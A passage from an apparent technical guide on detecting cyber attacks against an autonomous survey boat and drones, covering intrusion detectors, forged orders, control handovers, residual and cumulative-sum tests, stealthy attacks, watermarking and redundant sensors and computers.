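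Tufekci and Tunc recorded about 500,000 messages from a home-built drone during 100 to 120 minutes of flight. They flew five scenarios, one normal and four with attacks, ten times each. The LSTM classified 98.08% of the test data correctly, compared with 96.45% for a simpler network. Detection took about a quarter of a second, most of it spent waiting for 20 messages to arrive.

The researchers do not report the false alarm rate, which an operator needs to know. At the message rate in their recordings, the detector makes about 55,000 decisions an hour. If one in a thousand decisions on normal traffic were wrong and each error raised an alarm, a single vehicle would produce about 55 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require an error rate of about one in 1.3 million, and a test accuracy of 98% gives no reason to expect the detector to achieve that.

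*Recall* is the share of each class that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its labels that are correct. In the published scores, precision oddly equals recall squared for both networks (0.9808² = 0.9620). Averages weighted by class size give this result when a network puts everything into one class. That cannot fully explain the scores, because one class would have to make up 98% of the test data for one network and 96% of the same data for the other. But without counts of correct and wrong answers for each class, a buyer cannot tell how many attacks DUDE-IDS detected.

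On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small general-purpose computer, the detector used 3.5 of the four processor cores, and power consumption rose from 2.75 to about 5.1 watts before any attack began. On a Jetson Nano, which has a graphics processor, it used one core and about one extra watt. The survey boat can spare the power, but a detector running on a Raspberry Pi would need a separate computer because it leaves little processing capacity for other tasks.

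DUDE-IDS was trained on labelled examples of the four attacks, so its test doesn't show whether it can detect others. MAVIDS, another detector that runs on the drone, uses a baseline learned from flight logs, so it may flag a new kind of legitimate mission as an attack.

### A valid order at ten past three

At 03:10 on a Sunday, the survey boat receives an order to stop surveying and go to a point four kilometres outside its survey area. Someone has stolen the duty operator's key and is sending the order through the operator's own control station. The boat's checks give these results:

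| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and time | Pass | The sender has the right key, and the order is new |
| Sending station | Pass | This station currently controls the boat |
| Autopilot's fingerprint | Pass | Nobody has changed the program |
| Clocks on the CAN bus | Pass | The boat's own autopilot sends the rudder messages |
| Learned message sequence | Probably pass | A new destination is an ordinary kind of order |
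| Permitted area | Fail | The destination is four kilometres outside it |
| Approved plan | Fail | Nobody has filed a change |
| Usual hours | Fail | In three months, nobody has changed a destination at night |

The thief's order can be bit-for-bit identical to one from the operator, so any check that examines only the message will produce the same result for both. The boat can tell them apart only by using other information, such as the plan, the time, the destination or another person's confirmation. Schumann and colleagues similarly used context when they combined a legitimate change of settings with the oscillation that followed it.

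*AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of drone security, divides intrusion detection between the vehicle, nearby computers and the ground station. The boat can check the order against its permitted area without a radio link, while a server ashore can compare the order with the approved plan and with orders to the other nine boats. That server should be separate from the control station, because the thief is using the station.

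An honest operator may give the same order, for example when the harbour authority needs the boat out of a tanker's way at night and nobody has filed a change of plan. Suppose each boat gets two such orders a year, and the fleet of ten suffers one attack of this kind every five years. About 100 of every 101 alarms would then be false. That is tolerable because the operator would get only one alarm every two or three weeks and could settle each with a phone call. The boat should delay carrying out the order and continue its last confirmed plan, keeping clear of traffic by radar, until someone ashore confirms the change by a route separate from the control station, since a thief using the station could press a confirmation button there.

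A phone call does not help if the operator is dishonest and confirms the order. The owner can require a second person to sign orders to leave the area. This delays legitimate changes, so orders to slow down or turn away from the bank should not need a second signature. A dishonest operator who knows the rules may also wait until ten in the morning and choose a destination inside the permitted area but dangerously close to the bank. That order would pass every check in the table, so the boat also needs a minimum distance from the bank that no single operator can change.

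### Handing over control

A new operator takes control of the boat at every change of shift, which gives an attacker a chance to pose as that operator. Shrestha and colleagues describe a cruder method, in which the attacker jams the radio until the vehicle loses contact with its controller, then connects a different controller.

In the older MAVLink procedure, a control station asks for control with a passkey. The vehicle can refuse with a reply code for a wrong passkey or for "already under control". In the newer procedure, the vehicle regularly broadcasts which station controls it. Unless the current operator has allowed automatic takeover, the vehicle refuses a request from another station and notifies the current operator, who can then permit the change. A code update for QGroundControl, a popular control-station program, blocks joystick commands from a station that does not hold control.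 An attacker can use a program without this block, so the vehicle has to enforce the same rule.

These procedures identify a station by its number, which anyone with a shared key can fake. With a separate key for each operator, the boat can verify a handover in four steps:

1. The incoming operator sends a signed request.
2. The boat checks the signature and looks for the operator's name on a duty roster that the owner has signed.
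3. The current operator releases control with another signed message.
4. The boat switches to the new operator, informs both of them and the shore office, and refuses further orders from the old station.

The third step fails if the current operator has fallen ill or the station has crashed. Requiring a supervisor's signature for the takeover is safer than letting the newcomer take over after, say, 20 seconds of silence, because an attacker could create the silence by jamming. The boat may then have no operator for several minutes, so it needs a fallback mode that keeps it off the bank.

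Control may also change without any request, for example if an intruder edits the autopilot's record of who is in charge. To detect this, the separate monitor should keep its own log of completed handovers and check it against the sender of every order the autopilot carries out. If the sender does not match the log, the boat should report the last verified operator, the station now giving orders, the time of the change, the missing step and any orders carried out since. The report should go to the last verified operator and the shore office, because an intruder at the new station could close the alert unread. Ten boats with three shifts a day make 30 routine handovers daily, so each boat should log complete handovers and raise an alarm only when a step is missing.

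## Comparing sensor readings with a model of the vehicle

Unlike a forged order, a false satellite signal leaves no traces in the boat's messages, so the boat has to detect it from its own motion. A boat with a known heading and speed can only be in a small area one second later, and a satellite fix outside that area is suspect.

### Predicting the next reading

A model predicts the next reading from the vehicle's last state and the commands sent to its rudder and motors. The boat can predict its rate of turn from the rudder command. For its position, it can start from the last estimate and add one second of travel, using the compass heading and the speed from the log. It then divides the residual r, the reading y minus the prediction ŷ, by its normal spread σ (the standard deviation):

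z = r / σ

A z of 3 means a deviation three times the normal spread, whether the sensor measures metres or degrees, so the boat can use one scale for all its sensors.

Each prediction needs a starting point. The latest fix is noisy, while a position calculated only from compass and log gets worse as small errors add up. A *Kalman filter* combines the two:

new estimate = ŷ + K × r

K, the *gain*, lies between 0 and 1. The higher it is, the closer the estimate is to the latest fix and the further from the model's prediction. The filter calculates K from the sensor's usual error and how quickly the model's predictions go wrong. The same calculation gives σ.

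Suppose the boat gets one fix per second with a typical error of 2.2 metres, while wind, waves and errors in the log add about half a metre of uncertainty each second. The filter then settles at a gain of 0.2, and the residual has a spread of 2.5 metres. When the same errors build up over a minute, they produce the 5-metre spread of the once-a-minute check described earlier.

### Testing one reading at a time

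The simplest test raises an alarm when |z|, the size of z without its sign, exceeds a limit. If the errors follow a bell curve and each is independent of the last, a limit of 3 gives a false alarm on 0.27% of readings. At 3,600 readings an hour, that is about 10 false alarms an hour from one boat. Reducing them to one per 1,000 hours requires a limit of about 5.1. The contract's rate of one false alarm a day requires a limit of 4.4, or 11 metres.

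Many sensors report several numbers at once. The *chi-square test* squares the z of each number, adds the squares and compares the total with a limit. The formula also corrects for errors that are related to each other. For a single number it is the same test as before, since z² exceeds 9 whenever |z| exceeds 3. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) uses the test on a simulated drone, with a limit of 7.81 for a laser scanner that reports three numbers and 12.59 for a satellite receiver that reports six. Normal readings exceed each limit 5% of the time. The drone takes ten readings a second, so each sensor would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour if every reading over the limit triggered an alarm. For the boat's position, which has two coordinates, a limit of 22.7 would give one false alarm a day.

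A test of this kind catches sudden jumps but does badly against a slow drift. Each second the false position moves a little farther away, but the filter also moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards it. The residual grows only until the two movements balance, at

r = d / K

where d is the drift in metres per second. A drift of 1 m/s gives a residual of 5 metres, or two normal spreads, and a drift of 0.25 m/s gives 1.25 metres, only half a spread. With the limit at 4.4, the boat would miss nearly nine in ten of the fast attacks within the 25 seconds that the contract allows, and about 99% of the slow ones within 205 seconds. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes the same pattern in drones: residual detectors respond well to sudden offsets but stay silent for a long time during a slow drift.

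### Adding up small deviations

A residual of half a spread is unremarkable on its own, but 80 of them in the same direction are not. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S ← max(0, S + |z| − b)

The boat raises an alarm when the total, S, exceeds a limit. The allowance b is larger than the usual |z|, so S keeps falling back to zero during normal operation. Cho and Shin's clock-based detector used a similar sum to recognise a hostile device on a car's network.

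In normal operation |z| averages 0.8. With an allowance of 1.5 and a limit of 4.7, the boat raises less than one false alarm a day. A drift of 1 m/s raises the average |z| to 2.0, so S grows by about 0.5 a second and passes the limit in about nine seconds. The residual takes time to build up first, so the alarm comes on average about 18 seconds after the attack starts.

The slow drift is still a problem, because it increases the average |z| only from 0.8 to 0.9. Even with the best allowance for this drift, the sum would take several minutes to reach its limit, and the boat would be on the bank by then. Taking |z| discards the sign of each error, which is the most useful evidence of a steady drift. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of detection methods, lists a version that keeps the sign and uses two sums:

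S⁺ ← max(0, S⁺ + z − b)

S⁻ ← max(0, S⁻ − z − b)

Here errors to port and starboard cancel out, while a drift accumulates in one of the sums. With an allowance of 0.25 and a limit of 18.8 on each sum, the boat still raises only one false alarm a day. Detection takes an average of about 15 seconds for the fast drift and 80 seconds for the slow one, and well over 95% of attacks of both kinds trigger the alarm in time. In theory, this detector meets the contract, which the once-a-minute check did not.

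At sea, a steady current has the same effect on the residual as a spoofer. If the model leaves out a current of more than 0.125 m/s, one of the sums climbs until it raises a false alarm, and tidal currents near a channel can easily be that strong. A log that measures speed over the seabed instead of through the water would remove most of this error. Waves can also push several residuals in a row the same way, but the calculation assumed that errors are independent. The owner should therefore adjust the alarm limit using recorded voyages.

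A wrong value for σ can also delay detection. *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) tested a Kalman filter on a simulated power grid while an attacker slowly increased a false reading. The filter's noise value did not match the real noise, which delayed detection by both the simple residual test and the cumulative sum.

### Tests on drones and cars

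Building a model of a vehicle used to require a specialist who knew its control software. Choi, Lee and colleagues automated most of this work in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (2018). They started with textbook equations for each type of vehicle, then used a standard fitting program to estimate the values that differ between models, such as weight and steering response, from recorded missions. About five missions were enough. They call the finished equations *control invariants* because they describe how the vehicle should always respond to its commands.

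A short routine in the autopilot averages the squared differences between the predicted and measured values over a window of a few seconds. It raises an alarm when this average exceeds the largest value from the recorded missions. Choi and colleagues tested eleven combinations of vehicle and control software, including four real vehicles. They inserted code to falsify sensor readings, motor signals and control settings. The routine raised no false alarms in 20 new missions per vehicle, and it caught every attack in another 20, after an average of 0.2 seconds. It took 0.6 seconds to detect satellite spoofing on a small rover and 1.1 seconds to detect a corrupted control setting on a drone.

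These attacks were mostly violent, and several ended in a crash. At the end of each window, which was 2.6 seconds for one drone, the routine also deletes the accumulated error and restarts its model from the vehicle's reported state. On the survey boat, a drift of 0.25 m/s would shift the position by 0.65 metres in that time, far less than the error of a single fix. Because the error is deleted after each window, a spoofer could keep up this drift for hours without triggering the detector.

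In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) replaced the fixed window with a cumulative sum, which has no scheduled restart. They also used nonlinear equations, which more accurately describe effects such as how a drone's tilt changes the direction of its thrust. They built the detector into a drone and a model rally car, and report that it caught more attacks than control invariants did, sooner and with fewer false alarms. They also found that an attacker could crash a drone protected by control invariants without triggering an alarm.

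Even a nonlinear model makes errors, especially in sharp turns. *AVMON* (Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues) trains a neural network to predict these errors and subtracts them from the residual. On a closed-loop track, an ordinary Kalman filter's predictions were wrong by 1.77 metres on average and 8.92 metres at worst. Tuning the filter reduced the average error to 1.06 metres, and adding the network reduced it to 0.16 metres, with a maximum of 0.49 metres.

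Smaller errors allow a lower threshold. When Abdo and colleagues added a false offset to a ground vehicle's position, AVMON detected offsets below 1 metre, while SAVIOR detected only those above 5 metres. AVMON caught close to 100% of attacks on a drone with a false alarm rate below 1%, and SAVIOR would have needed a rate above 30% to do the same. If the 1% is per reading and the vehicle takes ten readings a second, an operator could get up to 360 false alarms an hour. Like other learned baselines, the network may do worse in conditions missing from its recordings.

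The three systems improve the model or the statistical test. *MARS* (Meng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) changes what the sensor is compared with. It addresses attacks on a drone's inertial unit, which loud sound at the right pitch or strong radio interference can disrupt. Without correct readings, the drone crashes within seconds. A spare inertial unit does not help, because the same sound affects both.

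Small sensors fitted to the drone count the turns of each propeller. From the four propeller speeds, a model calculates the lift and twisting force on the drone. A Kalman filter combines these with position and heading to estimate how the drone is tilting and turning, without using the inertial unit. The residual is the difference between the inertial unit's readings and this estimate. The detector uses a cumulative sum of this residual to determine when to raise an alarm.

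Meng and colleagues compared this with two detectors that used the ordinary estimate, which depends on the inertial unit. These are the results for one of the sound attacks in simulation:

| Detector | Detection rate with 1% false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, ordinary estimate | 79.2% | 1.512 s |
| Cumulative sum, ordinary estimate | 93.7% | 0.634 s |
| Cumulative sum, estimate from propeller speeds | 99.8% | 0.024 s |

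Replacing the chi-square test with the cumulative sum more than halved the delay, but using an independent estimate made it about 26 times shorter. A short delay matters because drones using three earlier recovery methods stayed in the air for only one to three seconds on average after such attacks. In real flights, with ten attacks of each of four kinds, the average delay was between 0.024 and 0.065 seconds. The drone kept hovering without its inertial unit and moved at most 0.27 metres from its position, or 0.47 metres in an artificial wind.

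The model is accurate only when the drone is nearly hovering, so a fast-moving drone has to brake before it can continue. MARS also cannot check the satellite receiver, because it uses the receiver's position reading to calculate its estimate.

*VIMU* (2025) addresses subtler attacks on a drone's gyroscopes. It filters out fast variations in the signals so that a small but persistent error stands out.

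### When the filter absorbs the attack

The ordinary estimate did badly in the MARS tests because false readings affected both the estimate and the measurements it was compared with. Any filter that uses the attacked sensor has this weakness to some degree. If the survey boat's filter had a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.2, a drift of 0.25 m/s would leave a residual of only 0.31 metres, and the boat would follow the spoofer almost exactly.

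A filter that also estimates the current prevents the false alarms that currents cause, but it is even worse at detecting gradual spoofing. If a spoofer shifts the reported position steadily at 0.25 m/s, the filter will eventually treat the movement as a current of 0.25 m/s, and the residual will return to zero. Bhatti and Humphreys designed their false signals to imitate a current.

To limit this, the owner can compare the estimated current with the tide tables and raise an alarm if they differ by more than a set amount. The owner can also calculate the position separately from a trusted fix, using only the compass and log. After ten minutes, random errors in this second calculation would typically amount to about 12 metres, while a drift of 0.25 m/s would have moved the satellite position by 150 metres. An unknown current of 0.1 m/s would add 60 metres of error in the same time, so this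 method also works best where the owner knows the currents well.

### Staying below the threshold

Quinonez and colleagues argue that no model can rule out stealthy attacks, because every real model has some error. If a model predicted a vehicle's motion perfectly, the vehicle would not need sensors. The detection threshold has to allow for the model's error, and an attacker can avoid detection by keeping false readings within that allowance.

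Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, tested attacks on vehicles protected by control invariants or Kalman filters. Their software observed a vehicle, typically for five to seven missions, to work out its model and threshold. It then attacked in three ways. The first added false values that stayed just below the threshold. The second delayed sensor readings for short periods, with pauses so that the errors did not accumulate. The third waited until the vehicle changed modes, such as from flying to landing, when predictions are poor and the threshold has to be loose. The attacks could push a drone more than 100 metres off course on a 5-kilometre mission, make a rover's mission over 50% longer, or crash a drone as it landed.

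The survey boat also has different modes. If its model is less accurate in the turns between survey lines, the boat should use a looser threshold only in those turns, so that an attacker cannot exploit the extra tolerance on the straight lines beside the bank.

A detection rate is not much use against an attacker who designs the attack to avoid detection. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed measuring how much harm an attacker can do per unit of time without triggering an alarm. They found that many published detectors do not limit this harm. Their poster, *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, plots the largest undetected deviation against the average time between false alarms, with one curve for tests that use each reading separately and another for tests that also use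 earlier readings.

This measure can be calculated for the boat in the worst case, where an attacker knows the filter and can set every satellite reading exactly. Against the single-reading test, the attacker keeps the residual just below 11 metres, and the filter moves its estimate by a fifth of that, 2.2 metres, every second. Against the two cumulative sums, the attacker can first use up the limit of 18.8, which moves the estimate by 9.4 metres. After that, any average z above the allowance of 0.25 would trigger the alarm, so the attacker can move the estimate by only 0.125 metres a second.

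| Test | False alarms | Largest undetected shift | Time to shift the boat 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | One a day | 2.2 m every second | 27 s |
| Single reading | One per 1,000 hours | 2.6 m every second | 23 s |
| Two cumulative sums | One a day | 9.4 m, then 0.125 m every second | 6 min 45 s |
| Two cumulative sums | One per 1,000 hours | 13.1 m, then 0.125 m every second | 6 min 15 s |

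The single-reading test hardly restricts this attacker, since 2.2 m/s is faster than the boat travels when surveying. With the cumulative sums, cutting false alarms from one a day to one per 1,000 hours leaves the boat unprotected for only 30 seconds longer. This is a much better trade-off than with the single-reading test, and a buyer could write it into the contract as "no undetected attack shall move the boat more than 60 metres in six minutes".

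The boat still ends up on the bank after six minutes. Abdo and colleagues make the same point about AVMON. It reduced the deviation a stealthy attacker could cause, but mainly it made the attack take longer. They suggest using the extra time for a slower or more resource-intensive check, such as a position from roadside equipment. The boat could likewise use a radar measurement to a charted beacon.

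Expressing harm in metres also avoids spending effort on deviations that do not matter. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, note that a false reading is dangerous only if it gets through the later stages of processing and changes what the vehicle does. This effect can be hard to predict in vehicles that use machine learning for control. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) points out that the harm then depends on how sensitive the learned controller is to errors in its position estimate. The boat's owner should therefore measure how far the boat itself moves in a trial, as well as how far its position estimate moves.

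### Attacks that leave no residual

Some attacks escape a cumulative sum because they produce no deviation from the model's predictions. An attacker can do this by falsifying the satellite position, the compass and the log together so that they describe a possible voyage. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* reports that early research on power grids found the same weakness. Carefully structured false readings could corrupt the estimate of the grid's state and still pass the usual residual tests. Quinonez and colleagues exclude attackers who control every sensor and actuator, because their detector needs at least one combination that can reveal the false data.

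An attacker with a single transmitter can also avoid raising the residual by starting early. If the spoofer is already active when the boat switches on its receiver, the filter takes the false position as its starting point. If that position is, for example, 100 metres too far west and the error stays constant, the boat appears to move as the model predicts, and the residual stays at its normal size for the whole voyage. The operator can detect the false position by comparing the first fix with the known position of the mooring.

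Residuals also don't help detect an attack that gives the vehicle a wrong destination but leaves its sensor readings accurate. A boat that obeys commands sent with a stolen key, or follows an altered chart, still moves as its model predicts, even if it is heading for the bank.

### Adding a secret signal to the commands

An intruder on the boat's internal network can replay old gyroscope readings while steering the boat somewhere else, as in the attack that Xue and colleagues described. On a long, straight survey line, the old readings look much like current ones, so the residual stays small. In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence against replay that engineers now call *physical watermarking*. The controller adds small, secret random variations to its commands and checks that the sensors show the vehicle responding to them. Replayed readings fail this check because they reflect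 the variations in earlier commands.

The survey boat could turn its rudder an extra 2 degrees to port or starboard, choosing the side at random every two seconds. Since the boat turns at 3 degrees per second for every 10 degrees of rudder, the extra 2 degrees should change its rate of turn by 0.6 degrees per second. Waves might cause random changes of 2 degrees per second, which would hide any single response. The monitor averages many responses, counting turns towards the chosen side as positive and turns away from it as negative. The average is about 0.6 degrees per second for genuine readings and about zero for replayed ones.

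With 400 variations, the random error in the average falls to 0.1. An alarm limit of 0.3, halfway between the two cases, gives about one false alarm in 740 tests. But 400 variations take more than 13 minutes. If each variation were 4 degrees, 100 would give the same certainty in 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

Larger variations reduce control quality. In the type of controller that Mo and Sinopoli analysed, the loss grows with the square of the variation, so doubling the rudder movement makes the loss four times as large. The boat holds a less steady survey line, uses more fuel and wears its rudder faster. Even with larger variations, the check takes far longer than the 25 seconds available during a fast drift, so it suits long stretches in open water, where the owner can wait for the answer.

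Watermarking also fails against an attacker who alters live readings instead of replacing them. If the attacker adds a small false turn to the gyroscope's true output, the readings still contain the response to the secret variations and the check passes. An intruder in the autopilot can also read each variation as it goes to the rudder, calculate the correct response and add it to false readings. The separate monitor could make this harder by generating the variations and sending them directly to the rudder, but it would then have some control over the steering, which adds risk.

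These variations would also do little to expose false satellite signals. They change the boat's heading by only a degree or two at a time and move it sideways by centimetres, which is too little to detect in a satellite position with an error of 2.2 metres. Detecting the pattern in the position would require larger manoeuvres. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the vehicle regularly switches to a different set of control settings and makes a few test manoeuvres. An attacker who does not know the settings cannot predict the correct motion. They did not test the idea, and the boat should not make such manoeuvres when it is 60 metres from a bank.

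## Using redundant sensors and computers

A residual can expose a false sensor only if the attacker has not also falsified the source of the prediction. The number of sources a boat needs therefore depends on how many an attacker can corrupt, and on whether the boat must only detect a disagreement, identify the false source, or continue operating with a correct value.

### Counting identical sensors

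Suppose the boat has several compasses, and an attacker can make any *s* of them show any heading. For now, assume that the good compasses agree exactly.

If an attacker can spoof s compasses, detecting the attack requires s + 1. At least one compass then stays correct and disagrees with any false heading. With only s compasses, the attacker could set them all to the same false heading.

If up to s compasses may be corrupted, the boat needs 2s + 1 to identify the false ones. With only 2s, half could show 90 degrees and half 110, and the boat couldn't tell which half was false. With one more, at least s + 1 show the true heading, so the boat can trust the majority. The boat therefore needs two compasses to notice an attack on one of them and three to correct it. If two may be corrupted, it needs three to notice the attack and five to correct it.

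Detecting a disagreement is enough when a machine can stop safely. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a Swedish railway control system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The survey boat has no equivalent safe state. If it stops beside the bank, the current may carry it aground, and it needs a reliable heading to turn away.

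The simplest way to carry on is to use the *median*, the middle value of an odd number of readings. Suppose two good sensors put the bank 59 and 61 metres away, and a false one reports 95. The average is 71.7 metres, which is dangerously wrong, but the median is 61. If the false sensor reported 5 metres, the median would be 59. Whatever the false sensor reports, the median stays in the range from 59 to 61.

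The boat doesn't have to identify the false sensor to do this. A reading of 62 metres could be an attack or ordinary noise, and the median is safe to use in both cases. The attacker still has a little influence, because a sensor that always reads high makes the median equal to the higher of the two good readings. If each good sensor has a typical error of 2.2 metres, this shifts the result by 1.2 metres on average, but the shift doesn't grow with time. If two of the three sensors are false, the attacker can set the median to any value.

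Before taking the median of several compass readings, the software should convert them to differences from a common direction. Otherwise, if two good compasses near north show 359 and 1 degrees and a false one shows 180, the median is the false reading. Measured from north, the readings become −1, 1 and 180, and the median is 1.

### Sensors that measure different things

Few boats carry three of everything, but different sensors can check each other through the laws of motion. Two positions a second apart, for example, also give a speed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when this is enough. They described the vehicle with two equations:

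x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, and A describes how the state changes from one moment to the next. The sensor readings are y, and C describes what each sensor measures. The attacker adds the false values e, which can be any size but affect only the corrupted sensors. In this model, the attacker corrupts the same sensors throughout.

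A system is *observable* if someone can work out its whole state from its readings over a period. As later papers state the result, the true state can be recovered when any s sensors are corrupted if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed. If two possible states differ in the readings of only 2s sensors, an attacker can make s of those sensors fit the false state while the other s fit the true one, which produces the same tie as with the compasses. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) compare this with error-correcting codes for digital messages in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*. They also show that detection alone requires the system to stay observable after any s sensors are removed.

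Suppose the boat has a satellite receiver, a radar that fixes its position from the distances to charted beacons, a log and a compass. The attacker can corrupt any one of them. The table compares pairs of voyages that differ in one respect:

| Difference between the voyages | Sensors whose readings differ | Attack noticed? | Attack corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Receiver, radar | Yes | No |
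| Speed | Receiver, radar, log | Yes | Yes |
| Heading | Receiver, radar, compass | Yes | Yes |

The boat can therefore find its true speed and heading despite the attack, but not its true position. If the receiver puts the bank 60 metres away and the radar puts it 10 metres away, the boat cannot use its log and compass to tell which is right, because their readings would be the same on a parallel course 50 metres to one side. It needs a third source of position, such as echo sounder depths matched to a chart, or a position calculated from a known starting point with log and compass.

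The table also applies only if the owner knows the current. Otherwise a false compass reading looks the same as a sideways current, and the boat would not even detect the attack.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that no system can correct attacks on half or more of its sensors, and that almost all systems, in the mathematical sense, can correct attacks on any number below half. The second result is less useful for real vehicles because "almost all" refers to systems with arbitrary numbers in A and C, while real vehicles have many exact zeros, such as the effect of position on a speed log. In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013), Shoukry and Tabuada simulated a ground vehicle that completed its course despite attacks on its motor encoders, which measure how fast the motors turn. An attack on any other sensor would have violated the condition. Designers should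 therefore check their own vehicle instead of relying on the number of sensors. The simplest check can require testing every combination of sensors, of which there are 64 for six sensors but over a billion for thirty.

### From theory to a vehicle

Sensors are noisy, so even uncorrupted ones never agree exactly. Mishra and colleagues run a separate Kalman filter on every group of sensors that could be the uncorrupted ones, and accept a group if its readings fit its filter's estimate. In a simulation with five sensors, two of them corrupted, only the correct group passed, out of ten possible groups of three. With 15 sensors, five of them corrupted, there are 3,003 possible groups. A method that rules out many groups at once made the search about ten times faster. The test's guarantee holds only over a long enough run of readings, which may take longer than the 25 seconds the boat has during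 a fast drift.

Heading adds another difficulty because it affects position nonlinearly. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the same 2s condition for nonlinear systems whose state can be calculated from a few outputs and their rates of change.

Pajic, Weimer and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Implementation of Attack-Resilient Cyberphysical Systems*, tested this approach on the LandShark, an electric ground robot with a GPS receiver, plus a wheel-speed encoder on each side. The robot had to hold a speed of 1 metre per second while the researchers attacked one sensor at a time, mostly by making it report 4 metres per second. It held its speed with the protection on, but not when they switched the protection off for about five seconds.

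All three sensors gave the robot's speed, so the test was closer to taking the median of three readings than to the harder case of the boat's position. The guaranteed accuracy was also modest: Pajic and colleagues calculated that an attack could make the speed estimate wrong by up to 0.72 metres per second, mainly because the GPS readings arrived at irregular times. Their method keeps the error within this limit but is not guaranteed to identify the corrupted sensor, or even to detect the attack.

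They also assumed that the attacker could corrupt only one of the three sensors, and acknowledged that there is no direct way to prove this. If the assumption is wrong, a safety guarantee based on it may fail abruptly instead of weakening gradually. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned controllers for radio networks, describes a guarantee that fails this way once its condition no longer holds.

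A vehicle can sometimes stay safe even then. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) describes a simulated vehicle with so many corrupted sensors that four different starting states fitted the readings equally well. The controller chose commands that were safe for all four. The survey boat could do the same when its receiver and radar give different distances to the bank, since turning away is right whether the bank is 60 metres away or 10. This wouldn't work in a narrow channel if one position put the danger to port and the other to starboard.

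Redundant sensors also cannot help if the attacker controls the rudder. Pajic and colleagues call the lack of spare actuators the biggest limitation, because an attacker could take over a vehicle even if its position estimate is accurate.

### Computers that must agree

The owner may want several computers to calculate the rudder angle, so that an intruder in one cannot steer the boat. If they all receive the same inputs and send their results to a simple circuit that takes the median, 2f + 1 computers are enough to tolerate *f* faulty ones. However, an attacker could then target the circuit.

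When redundant computers have to agree by exchanging messages, a faulty computer can send different messages to different recipients. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, if the messages are unsigned, it takes at least 3f + 1 computers to reach agreement when f of them are faulty.

Three computers cannot tolerate a fault in one of them. Suppose computer A sends B an order to turn and sends C an order to continue. B checks with C, which reports that A's order was to continue. B cannot tell whether A sent contradictory orders or C is misreporting an order to turn.

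A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. If A tells B and C to turn but tells D to continue, B, C and D compare the orders they received. Each then has two reports of "turn" and one of "continue", so all three turn. If D is faulty instead, B and C each have A's order and a correct report of it from the other, which outvote D's report. Tolerating two faulty computers requires seven computers in total and another round of messages.

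Signatures reduce the number of computers needed, because if computer A sends contradictory orders to B and C, they can show each other the orders A signed. Three computers are then enough to tolerate one faulty computer, as long as the intruder has not stolen the keys of the other two.

### Sources that fail together

All these counts assume that when an attacker corrupts one source, the others are unaffected. Suppose each of three sources has a 1% chance of giving false data on a given voyage. If they fail independently, at least two give false data on about 3 voyages in 10,000. If they also share a weakness that makes all three give false data on one voyage in 1,000, this rises to about 13 in 10,000.

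Identical sensors share almost every weakness. If a boat takes the median position from one satellite receiver, the radar and the echo sounder, a spoofer corrupts only one of three sources, and the median stays close to the true position. If the owner adds two more satellite receivers, the same transmitter corrupts three of five sources, and the median becomes the false position. The extra receivers protect against a broken receiver, but all three satellite receivers should count as one source when the boat calculates the median.

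Separately written programs may not fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180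 degrees. Knight and Leveson had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment, and they did not think the specification caused these mistakes.

The published failure counts also show that voting was well worth having. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average. In an average team of three, two or more programs failed together on about 37 cases in a million, so a majority vote would have been roughly 19 times more reliable than one program. If the failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on only about one case in a million, so anyone who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

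Random tests rarely trigger a shared mistake, but an attacker who finds the input that triggers it can send that input every time.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one application and from programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and that it did not show multi-version programming to be useless. Some supporters of multi-version programming still criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that, at the reliability the most critical systems need, no experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently.

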